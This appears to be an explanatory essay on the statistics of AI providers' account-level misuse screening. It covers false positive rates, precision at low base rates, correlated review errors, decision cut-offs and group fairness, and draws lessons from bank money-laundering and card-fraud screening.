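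| Base rate | 1% of legitimate users flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% (the example) | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Even if the provider in the example cut its false positive rate by 99%, slightly more than half of the users it flagged would still be legitimate.

The 8 percent row comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee harmful actions. It assumes that about 8 percent of real-world queries are malicious, under a broad definition of malice. Because this is a share of queries rather than people, and the definition is broad, a provider looking for people who are planning cyberattacks should expect a far lower base rate.

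Test results can overstate precision for the same reason. On a test set in which half the accounts belonged to misusers, the invented score would have a precision of 98.9 percent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* avoids this problem by reporting the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, because misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark designed to study it.

### One threshold, several false positive rates

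The false positive rate also depends on which legitimate users a provider measures. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for cyber misuse in a model's internal activity. At the same setting, it flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A penetration tester's sessions are probably more like those in the main test.

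Both figures are rates per session, and most people have more than one session. If false alarms were independent, a programmer with 100 ordinary sessions would have a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9944^100). A provider that restricted accounts after a single flag could restrict nearly half of such programmers while accurately reporting a false positive rate of 0.56 percent per session. Waiting for several flags reduces this risk, though less for people whose work regularly resembles misuse.

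Long sessions also give a monitor more chances to make a mistake. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might interrupt long-running agent tasks, as well as work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Adding a second review

The provider can review flagged accounts before it restricts anyone. Suppose its review upholds the flag for 90 percent of the misusers and 5 percent of the legitimate users. If the review's mistakes are independent of the score's, 810 misusers and about 5,000 legitimate users remain flagged, and precision rises to 14 percent. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that the likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply. The score has a ratio of 90 and the review has a ratio of 18, so together they have a ratio of 1,620.

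This is a big improvement, but there are still about six legitimate users for every misuser, and the provider now misses 190 misusers instead of 100. At ten minutes per account, the 100,890 reviews would keep about nine people busy for a year.

Reviews are rarely independent of the score, because reviewers tend to see the same evidence. If a penetration tester's code looks like an attack to a classifier, it may well look like one to a second model reading the same transcript. A human reviewer who knows the account was flagged may also be inclined to agree. The next table shows what happens if the review repeats the score's mistake for some wrongly flagged users and judges the rest independently.

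| Check | Misusers still flagged | Legitimate users still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Independent review | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Review repeats 10% of the mistakes | 810 | 14,500 | 5% |
| Review repeats 50% of the mistakes | 810 | 52,500 | 1.5% |

There is good evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The exact figure may not carry over to misuse detection, which is a different task.

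It is less clear whether a provider could solve this by using another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlap about as much between developers as within one.

A reviewer with different evidence would help more. Balayla recommends following a positive result with a different test rather than repeating the same one. For the penetration tester, that could mean checking the client's written permission, which the classifier never saw. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate" them. This is sensible, but both can still misread the same ambiguous request.

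### How sure a provider should be

Whether 0.9 percent or 14 percent is enough depends on what the provider plans to do and on how bad each kind of mistake is. The rule is the same as for age prediction. If *p* is the probability that a user is a misuser, C_wrong the cost of restricting a legitimate user and C_miss the cost of missing a misuser, the provider should restrict the account when

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

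If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the cut-off for restricting a user is a 1 percent chance of misuse. A flagged user has a 0.9 percent chance, so the flag isn't enough to justify a restriction. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1 percent and the flag is easily enough.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes such ratios as a rate of exchange. A provider that considers missing a misuser 99 times as bad as a wrong restriction would accept up to 99 wrong restrictions to stop one misuser, but using the score results in 111.

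C_miss should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If half of the restricted misusers continue with another account, misuse that is 198 times as harmful as a wrong restriction counts as only 99 times as harmful. The score's flag then fails the test, although it would pass if every restricted misuser gave up.

Average precision can also hide groups of flagged accounts that contain few misusers. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring accounts contain 700 of the 900 flagged misusers, a precision of 7 percent, while the other 90,890 flagged accounts contain only 200, or 0.2 percent. With a precision cut-off of 0.5 percent, the flagged group as a whole passes at 0.9 percent, but the provider would do less harm by leaving the lower-scoring 90,890 accounts alone.

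OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the relative weights they give to false alarms and misses, but OpenAI has said that it prefers false alarms. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks for users, OpenAI warned that this preference would sometimes block safe uses.

### Weaker evidence for milder actions

As with age prediction, a provider needs less evidence for a mild restriction than for a ban. Balayla makes the same point about medicine, where doctors may be justified in starting a fairly harmless treatment for a severe disease before they are certain of the diagnosis.

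Milder actions usually prevent less harm, too, which raises the cut-off. The table uses invented units of harm to take both effects into account.

| Action | Harm to a legitimate user | Harm prevented if the user is a misuser | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Stricter refusals for dual-use work | 10 | 600 | 1.6% |
| Ban | 500 | 900 | 36% |

On these numbers, the score's flag alone would justify only extra monitoring. After an independent review, the 14 percent probability would justify stricter refusals, but not a ban. The threshold for a ban is higher than 36 percent because the provider could use stricter refusals instead. Compared with stricter refusals, a ban does 490 more units of harm to a legitimate user and prevents 300 more units of harm if the user is a misuser, so it is the better choice only above 62 percent.

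The monitoring row assumes that legitimate users barely mind being watched, which many would dispute.

Reversing mistakes quickly also lowers the cut-off. If a wrongly banned user could get their account back within a day, the harm might fall from 500 to 20, and the cut-off might fall to about 2 percent. But this works only if misusers can't get their accounts back just as easily.

OpenAI has moved towards milder responses to cybersecurity flags. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI wrote that it no longer moved flagged users to a weaker model. Instead, it blocked individual messages and used account-level thresholds that could lead to human review. Vaughan's guide still described account-wide rerouting in April, so the change may not have reached every product by then.

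### Why these rates are hard to measure

To calculate precision, a provider needs to know which flagged users were misusers, and it seldom finds out. For example, it usually doesn't learn whether someone who asked for exploit code went on to attack anyone, so it has to rely on a judgement of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues used an AI judge to label their data and left out passages whose label it couldn't settle. Such a judge can determine whether content breaks a policy, but not what the user meant to do with it.

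Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many users were wrongly flagged. Suppose 5 percent of the 99,990 wrongly flagged users appeal and win, and the provider counts every other flagged user as a misuser. It will calculate a precision of 95 percent, when the true figure is 0.9 percent.

Providers also watch flagged users more closely, which can make a score look better than it is. Suppose reviewers check every flagged account and 1 percent of the others, and never make a mistake. They will find all 900 flagged misusers but only about one of the 100 the score missed. The score will then appear to catch 99.9 percent of misusers, when it actually catches 90 percent. In medicine this is called *verification bias*, and it arises when only some patients, chosen partly because of how ill they seem, get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to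 a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Uneven checking can make a harmless habit look like a sign of misuse. If night workers misuse a service as often as everyone else, but the provider reviews ten times as large a share of their accounts, it will record ten times as many violations per person for night workers as for other users. If the provider trains its next risk score on those records, the score will rise for night use, and the provider will review night workers even more.

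Banning a user also prevents the provider from learning what that user would have done next, just as a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), error measures that depend on the missing outcomes can't be determined from such data without further assumptions. Training a model only on the people who were let through isn't safe either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which such a model ends up arbitrarily far from the right answer.

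The problem is less severe for mild restrictions. A user who faces stricter refusals can keep using the service, and their later requests may make it clearer whether they are a web developer or an intruder. A provider could also leave a random 1 percent of flagged accounts unrestricted and observe how they are used. In the example, that would be about 1,009 accounts, nine of them belonging to misusers. The better data might justify this risk if the misusers send spam, but not if they are working on a pathogen.

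### What outsiders would need to know

Outsiders can learn a lot from how many accounts a provider restricts and the largest number of misusers it could plausibly have. If it restricts 100,890 accounts and has at most 1,000 misusers, at least 99,890 of the restricted users are legitimate, however good the score is. Judging the whole system would take a few more figures:

- **Accounts restricted, by type of action and how long it lasted.** The provider should also give the total number of active accounts, since a share of traffic could come from a few heavy users or from many light ones.
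- **Precision.** Reviewers should judge a random sample of flagged accounts, mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which are which. The provider should publish its definition of misuse and the share of cases that reviewers couldn't decide.
- **The false positive rate per account.** It should come from ordinary use, with separate figures for fields such as security and biology, where honest work looks most like misuse.
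- **The assumed base rate.** *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating it along with the uncertainty in the results, and calculating precision for a plausible range of base rates.
- **The detection rate.** The provider could estimate this by having testers pose as misusers. Checking random unflagged accounts would be hopeless in the example, because only about one in 99,000 belongs to a misuser.

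A random sample of 1,000 flagged accounts would be enough to estimate precision. In the example, reviewers would expect to find about nine misusers in that sample, which would put precision between roughly 0.5 and 1.7 percent. That range is narrow enough to rule out a ban in most cases.

Publishing a low detection rate could encourage people to attempt misuse, so a provider could reasonably show that figure only to an outside auditor. The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold precision or the false positive rate, because attackers can't learn from either one which signals to avoid.

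## Lessons from money-laundering and payment-fraud screening

Banks have screened customers for money laundering and card fraud for decades. Card issuers soon hear about most of the fraud they miss, so they can correct their models, but banks looking for launderers seldom find out whether they were right. These banks face fines for missing a case, and they now send governments millions of reports a year.

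### From a cash deposit to a closed account

Suppose the owner of a small cleaning firm in Texas deposits $9,200 in cash on Monday, Wednesday and Friday because her clients pay in cash. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. Some criminals make smaller deposits to avoid the report, a crime known as *structuring*. Her bank can't distinguish her from those criminals by the deposits alone.

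Most banks use software to look for such patterns. According to *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), they usually feed it payments in daily, weekly or monthly batches. The software mostly applies rules that look for signs such as unusual cash use, bursts of transfers or payments to high-risk countries. Some systems also compare customers with their own past behavior or with similar customers, which is closer to a behavioral risk score. A match produces an *alert*.

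At a large bank, an alert can pass through three levels of review. Analysts at the first level close the obvious false alarms. A second team checks whether there are grounds for concern and may ask the customer for information. Experienced investigators take the remaining cases and advise on whether to file a *suspicious activity report* with the government.

In the US, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, where police and other agencies can search them. The bank needs only a suspicion to file one. It may then keep the cleaner as a customer, or it may rate her as high risk or close her account even if nobody charges her with a crime.

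### Where "95 percent false" comes from

Writers on money laundering often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. Academic papers tend to repeat such figures without measuring them. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) gives "over 90%" and cites another paper. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98 percent, citing a report from the same year. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) also relies on a second-hand figure when it says the share can exceed 98 percent.

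Redhead found estimates from EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, consultancies that advise banks on this kind of work. He put the overall range at about 70 to 95 percent, and most of the people he interviewed said 80 to 90 percent.

The best evidence is a count in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, for which 19 large and midsize US banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. The banks filed one report for every 25 alerts, so about 96 percent of alerts produced no report if each report came from a single alert. In practice, several alerts can contribute to one report, and some reports begin with a bank clerk's suspicion rather than an alert. The institute lobbies for banks and wants lighter rules, but its count is still better evidence than a consultant's impression.

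The popular claim is therefore about right for big US banks, but it doesn't hold everywhere. In an EY survey that Redhead quotes, 14 percent of alerts in retail banking led to reports, compared with 0.2 percent in capital markets.

An alert is loosely called "false" when an analyst decides not to file a report. The customer may still be a launderer, and a customer who is reported may be innocent. Bankers call the share of false alerts the "false positive rate", but because it is a share of alerts, a high figure means low precision.

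Better software can reduce false alerts, but most of the remaining alerts may still be false. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* ran payments through 70 to 100 rules and tested a model that scored some of the simpler alerts and closed the lowest-scoring ones. Redhead's interviewees, some of them vendors, thought tools like this could cut false alerts by 40 to 50 percent. But if 95 of every 100 alerts are false, halving the false ones leaves 47.5 false alerts and 5 true ones, so about 90 percent are still false. These models also learn from analysts' past decisions and may just repeat them.

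Bank staff seem to raise much better alerts than software does. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of the alerts raised by front-office staff become reports, against 2 to 10 percent of those from software. Part of this gap is expected, since staff have already applied some judgement before they raise an alert. But they also know things about the customer that a list of payments leaves out.

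### How many reports anyone uses

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The UK received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

FinCEN's evidence that the reports are useful comes mainly from investigators. Of the cases the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6 percent had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, and 11.7 percent of investigations began with a filing. These figures show that filings matter to investigators, but both are shares of investigations, so they would stay the same if banks filed more useless reports.

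The share of the reports that anyone uses is harder to find out. FinCEN lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that mention the subjects of five FBI programs, or 0.4 percent of a year's filings. The FBI is one of 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool, so the true share is surely higher. FinCEN may not know the true share either. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FinCEN received limited data on how law enforcement used the reports.

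Other estimates of how often reports are useful are low, though they measure different things. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey in which about 10 percent of reports in the EU were likely to have immediate investigative value. Redhead also cites former police officials who guessed 1 to 2 percent. A report that nobody follows up can still become useful years later.

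Another figure in circulation, 5.4 percent, is for the reports that banks file automatically on large cash transactions. It comes from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement accessed 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Banks file these reports without suspecting anyone, so the low figure is less damning than it would be for reports based on suspicion.

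Put together, the Bank Policy Institute's numbers imply that 1,000 alerts produce about 40 reports and one or two follow-up inquiries.

The same survey offers a rough test of account-level labels. The banks had rated about 2.36 million customers "high risk". At the median bank, roughly 6 percent of those customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. The ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because a high-risk rating is meant to bring closer attention, not to accuse the customer. But a bank that closed all those accounts would mostly be dropping customers it had not reported.

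### Money stopped and money spent

The UK government considers it a "realistic possibility" that criminals launder £100 billion a year through the UK or its companies, according to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025). Authorities recovered £243.3 million in the year to March 2024, about 0.24 percent of that amount. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports a similarly low rate in the EU, where organised crime earns an estimated €139 billion a year or more. Europol's older survey, *Does crime still pay*, found that authorities confiscated 1.1 percent of estimated criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

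Figures for the amounts recovered are fairly reliable, but Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* warns that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers". Even if the UK's £100 billion estimate were ten times the true figure, authorities would be recovering only 2.4 percent of the total.

The Home Office found that suspicious activity reports had helped keep £230.4 million from suspected criminals in the year to March 2023, 36 percent of the total value denied to them that year. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives a record £382.6 million for 2024–25. Neither figure includes deterrence, which could be substantial, since the screening presumably leads some criminals to avoid banks.

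The 19 US banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a later survey by the same institute, which found that each suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At that rate, last year's 4.8 million reports would have occupied about 50,000 people full time. The institute is a lobby and has a reason to estimate high, but FinCEN's estimate reportedly leaves out time spent reviewing alerts. Redhead also quotes a worldwide compliance cost of $180.9 billion from LexisNexis, which deserves less weight because LexisNexis sells compliance products.

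### Why banks report too much and drop customers

Banks can face large penalties for failing to file reports. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank. Redhead notes that FinCEN has also fined banks for capping alerts at the number their investigators could handle. GAO reported in 2020 that regulators had cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few violations were serious enough to require formal action.

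Filing an unnecessary report takes some staff time, but John Court told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for accidental omissions encourage banks to over-report (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). He described a bank that law enforcement had praised for its investigations while examiners criticised its paperwork on the same cases. Feedback rarely corrects the habit because, according to the American Bankers Association, a bank that files a report typically "hears nothing more".

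The same incentives affect account closures. Suppose the cleaner's account earns her bank $100 a year, and the bank would expect to pay $200,000 in fines and legal costs if she turned out to be a launderer. Using the cut-off rule from earlier, the bank does better by closing her account if the chance that she is a launderer exceeds

100 / (100 + 200,000) = 0.05 percent.

Losing the account might cost her $5,000 in missed payments and lost business. If the bank had to count that too, the cut-off would rise to 5,100 / (5,100 + 200,000), or about 2.5 percent. The bank's original cut-off is about 50 times too low because the customer bears most of the cost of a mistaken closure.

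A bank may also drop a customer it doesn't suspect. If a small money-transfer firm brings in $5,000 a year in fees and costs $8,000 to monitor, the bank loses money on it even if every transfer is honest. Dropping whole classes of customers for this reason is called *de-risking*. Court says examiners' second-guessing has pushed banks to label everyday customers "high risk", and that banks generally can't feasibly keep customers with that label.

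### Who loses access to banking

The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified three groups that de-risking often affects: small and midsize money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through US banks. Immigrants often rely on the transfer firms to send money home, so they can lose that service even if their own bank accounts stay open. The Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, but screening rules still contribute because compliance costs help make these customers unprofitable.

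GAO surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico for a 2018 report and estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. That figure is a share of banks, not customers, so it doesn't show how many closures were mistakes.

Charities report banking problems more often than they report harm to their projects from those problems. In another 2018 report, GAO examined 18 US-funded humanitarian projects. The organizations running 15 of them had experienced banking problems, such as delayed or refused transfers, somewhere in their work over the previous five years. Seven had experienced such problems on the project GAO examined, but only one said the problems had harmed it.

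The evidence of unfair treatment is weaker still for *politically exposed persons*, people with prominent public roles and their families and close associates, whom banks must check more carefully because of the risk of corruption. After British politicians complained, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms treated them. It reported in 2024 that most firms did not make excessive checks and that none would refuse an account because of a person's status alone, although all could improve. The UK had already changed the law that January so that firms start by treating domestic politicians as lower risk than foreign ones. Migrants sending money home don't have comparable influence over the law.

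### Easing the fear of a miss

US regulators are now trying to reduce pointless reporting. In October 2025, FinCEN clarified that cash activity just below the $10,000 threshold doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, which should help the cleaner. It also told banks they don't have to document each decision not to file. Court warns that this guidance will help only if bank examiners follow it.

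In April 2026, FinCEN and three other agencies proposed new rules that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve followed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Fed would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones. The rules were still proposals in late October.

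If regulators adopt the proposed changes, banks should have less reason to file reports purely to protect themselves. The changes would reduce the penalty for missing suspicious activity, but they wouldn't penalize a bank for wrongly closing an account. De-risking, in which banks drop customers they consider risky, may therefore be harder to fix than over-reporting.

### Why card fraud is easier to learn from

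When a thief uses someone's card, the cardholder usually notices and disputes the payment, so the bank learns that its model missed a fraud. One of Redhead's interviewees contrasted this with money laundering, where no customer rings up to report the crime ("launderers don't leave a calling card").

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 75 million card transactions over three years. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day, and the bank learns whether most other payments were fraudulent only later, after customers have had a chance to dispute them. The paper found that a system detected fraud better when it learned from the investigators' findings separately from the delayed information. Banks looking for launderers may never get that delayed information.

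Feedback also makes it possible to use a customer's history well. In *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2018), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues used past transactions to build 237 features describing each payment and the cardholder's habits. They tested their model on 1.852 million payments that were not used to train it, all from a large multinational bank. The model cut false positives by 54 percent and saved an estimated €190,000. The test used old data, so it doesn't show how customers or thieves would react to the model. But it is good evidence that scoring habits can spare honest people false alarms when it is known which past payments were fraudulent.

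Wedge and colleagues also repeat an industry estimate that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Many of the larger figures for wrongly declined payments come from companies that sell fraud tools, and those companies profit if retailers believe their current tools turn away good customers.

Wrong declines are harder to count than missed fraud. The bank learns of its mistake if the cardholder confirms the purchase by text message, but if the cardholder just uses another card, the bank may record the decline as a successful block.

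The Home Office reports that the UK finance industry prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, or 67p in every £1 attempted. Any honest payment that the industry mistook for fraud would inflate that figure. Even so, card screening has clearly shown better results than money-laundering screening.

### Does the comparison hold for AI access?

AI companies share some features with each kind of screening.

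| | Money laundering | Card fraud | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about misses | Rarely | Usually, through disputes | Sometimes, through victims or investigators |
| Cost of a miss to the company | Fines | The stolen money, unless the retailer bears it | Lawsuits, lost trust and political pressure |
| Telling the customer | US law forbids disclosing a suspicious activity report | Banks often ask the customer to confirm a payment | Mostly the company's choice |
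| Customer's alternatives | Another bank under the same rules | Another card | Another model, perhaps a weaker one |
| Worst case | Money for terrorists or drug cartels | An emptied account | Help with a weapon that could kill many people |

Screening for AI access is closer to money-laundering screening than to payment-fraud screening in how little feedback it gets, because a provider seldom learns what someone did with its model's answers. But AI companies have a large advantage because they can read the conversation, while a bank sees little more than an amount and a recipient. Someone who asks how to spread through a hospital's network reveals far more about their intent than someone who deposits $9,200.

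AI companies can also choose to get much better feedback about their false positives. A company that tells users about a restriction and lets them respond will hear from some of the people it has misjudged, as card issuers do. A US bank that has filed a suspicious activity report has less choice, because the law bars it from telling the customer about the report.

AI companies so far face less pressure than banks to restrict too many people. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have examiners who check every year whether they missed a suspicious user, and they lose subscription income when they ban an honest one. But one subscription is worth little compared with the cost of a lawsuit or a scandal, so they still have a financial reason to restrict customers they have doubts about. If a law fined AI companies for every misuser they missed and ignored wrongful restrictions, they would have the same reasons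 as banks to over-report and to drop customers who are expensive to vet. A security researcher with no employer, for instance, might cost more to check than a subscription brings in.

Wrongly restricting an AI user does less harm than wrongly closing a bank account, because the user can usually switch to another company's model. A programmer can do this the same afternoon, whereas most people can't easily receive wages or pay rent without a bank. But switching only works if the other company decides differently. More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected laundering with one another, and more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in 2025. If AI companies shared flags in the same way, they could catch more banned attackers, but one company's mistake could then lock an honest user out of several models.

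The biggest difference between payment screening and AI screening is how much harm the worst case does, and this gives AI companies a serious reply to complaints about false alarms. Suppose that wrongly declining a card payment does $20 of harm and missing a fraud does $500. The bank should decline the payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 percent. Now suppose that refusing a virology question costs an honest researcher $1,000, while answering it for a would-be attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million. The company should refuse if the chance that the user is an attacker is above about one in 10,000, even though this can mean refusing thousands of honest researchers to stop one attacker.

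This argument justifies refusing the virology question, but not closing the researcher's account. A ban would need a further reason, such as stopping an attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces. The argument also doesn't apply to spam or ordinary scams, where losses are more like those from card fraud.

Even when the stakes are catastrophic, more alerts don't necessarily mean more safety. Suppose a team can properly review 100 accounts a day and recognizes a dangerous user 80 percent of the time. If the company sends it 100 accounts a day, one of them dangerous, the team will find 0.8 dangerous users a day on average. If the company lowers its threshold and sends 2,000 accounts a day, two of them dangerous, the team can review only one in 20 and will find 0.08, unless it can tell which ones to review first. Automatic refusals don't depend on reviewers' time, so a company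 can tolerate far more false alarms when it blocks a single answer than when it asks people to investigate the user.

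## Unequal burdens on legitimate users

A risk score's false alarms can fall much more heavily on some legitimate users than on others, even if the provider never considers race, sex or nationality. The effect is hard to measure because providers often don't know these traits of their users. No AI company appears to have published error rates by group for its account-level restrictions or its age prediction. The best evidence comes from courts, tax offices and welfare agencies.

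### Different rules and different results

*Disparate treatment* means applying different rules to people because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means that a rule burdens one group more heavily than others without mentioning that group. According to the National Law Review, disparate impact can occur "even where there is no apparent discriminatory intent".

A provider that demanded passports only from Russian citizens would be engaging in disparate treatment. Demanding them from all VPN users, regardless of nationality, would probably still disproportionately affect people from countries that censor the internet.

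If a provider restricts only one of two accounts that have exactly the same history and whose owners differ only in nationality, that is disparate treatment. A provider that treats such accounts alike may still have a disparate impact, restricting one nationality more often because people from the two countries don't have the same histories on average.

### Who resembles a misuser

Most of the links between signals and groups of users are plausible guesses. The table marks the exceptions.

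| Signal | Legitimate users it may catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New account | First-time users, people replacing a lost account | Plausible |
| Night-time use | Shift workers, parents of babies | Plausible |
| Shared device | Families with one tablet, library users | Plausible |
| VPN | Remote workers, people in censored countries | Plausible |
| Unusual location | Migrants, travellers, airline crews | Complaints, but no rates |
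| Security or biology topics | Penetration testers, toxicologists | Measured for security content |
| Writing that seems young | Teachers, parents, adults writing in a second language | Complaints from adults, but no rates by group |

A new customer has no record of ordinary use to offset one odd request. For most people this disadvantage fades within weeks. But when a company launches in a new country, all its customers there have this disadvantage at the same time.

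Night-time use could count against the nurse from the earlier example, and also against people who work in the daytime. If a programmer in Manila connects through her employer's network in Chicago, a provider that assumes she is in Chicago will think she works through the night.

A shared device mixes several people's behavior into one record. If a father and his 12-year-old daughter use the same account, her homework questions could lead an age prediction system to classify him as a teenager. If they use it at the same time on two devices, their activity may also resemble the simultaneous sessions that OpenAI treats as suspicious.

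VPNs often make a user's location look unusual. An employee in Berlin who switches a company VPN on and off may appear to jump between Germany and the United States. Migrants can look suspicious for longer, because their payment card, phone number and connection may come from different countries. The Russians abroad who complained to Meduza about losing their Claude accounts may have had this problem, but nobody has established how often it happens.

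Security content is the only signal with a measured difference in flag rates. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged harmless sessions in its main test almost ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. This result compares kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether the monitor makes more mistakes about women or people of any particular nationality.

OpenAI lists general topics among the signals it uses to estimate age but doesn't mention writing style. Topics alone could lead a provider to mistake a teacher who spends her evenings preparing worksheets for a minor. If a provider also considered style, it might make the same mistake with adults who use simple language because they have a learning disability or are still learning the language.

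Several signals can also have a single cause. Suppose a new account, a VPN and a foreign login are each twice as common among misusers as among legitimate users. A score that treats them as independent evidence multiplies the odds of misuse by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But someone who has just moved abroad may have all three because of the move. If the three signals together are no stronger evidence than one, they should only double the odds, so the score overstates the odds by a factor of four.

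### Equal error rates or equal precision

A provider that wanted to treat two groups fairly could pursue two reasonable aims, but they usually conflict. One is equal *false positive rates*, which means that a legitimate user in either group has the same chance of being wrongly flagged. The other is equal *precision*, which means that a flag is equally good evidence of misuse in either group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the two with this equation:

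FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the group's false positive rate, p is its base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of misusers the score misses.

The equation follows from counting. Suppose a group has 100,000 users, of whom 100, or 0.1 percent, are misusers. A score that misses 10 percent of the misusers flags 90 of them. If its precision is 10 percent, those 90 are a tenth of everyone it flags, so it also flags 810 legitimate users, about 0.8 percent of the group's 99,900.

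In a second hypothetical group of the same size, the base rate is 0.2 percent, and the score flags 180 of the 200 misusers. To keep precision at 10 percent, it must also flag 1,620 of the group's legitimate users, or about 1.6 percent. A legitimate user in this group is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first group, even though flagged users in both groups are equally likely to be misusers.

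The provider can remove that gap only by accepting a different one.

| What the provider keeps equal | False positive rate (first / second group) | Precision | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and misses | 0.8% / 1.6% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| False positives and misses | 0.8% / 0.8% | 10% / 18% | 10% / 10% |
| False positives and precision | 0.8% / 0.8% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 55% |

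The table shows only which combinations are arithmetically possible. A real score may not be able to achieve all of them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three conditions. Scores should match the actual rate of misuse in each group, so that 10 percent of people given a 10 percent risk are misusers. The average score for legitimate users should be the same in each group, and so should the average score for misusers. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof also applies when people make the decisions, so replacing the software with staff wouldn't avoid the conflict.

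The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were true. Of the Black defendants, 51 percent reoffended within two years, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. Even if high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

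Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have required the tool to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. An AI company that did this would need to know each user's group and apply a different rule to each group, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

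Better evidence is a more promising way to help both groups. If it raised precision in the example from 10 to 50 percent, the number of legitimate users flagged would fall from 810 to 90 in the first group and from 1,620 to 180 in the second, although the second group's rate would still be twice as high.

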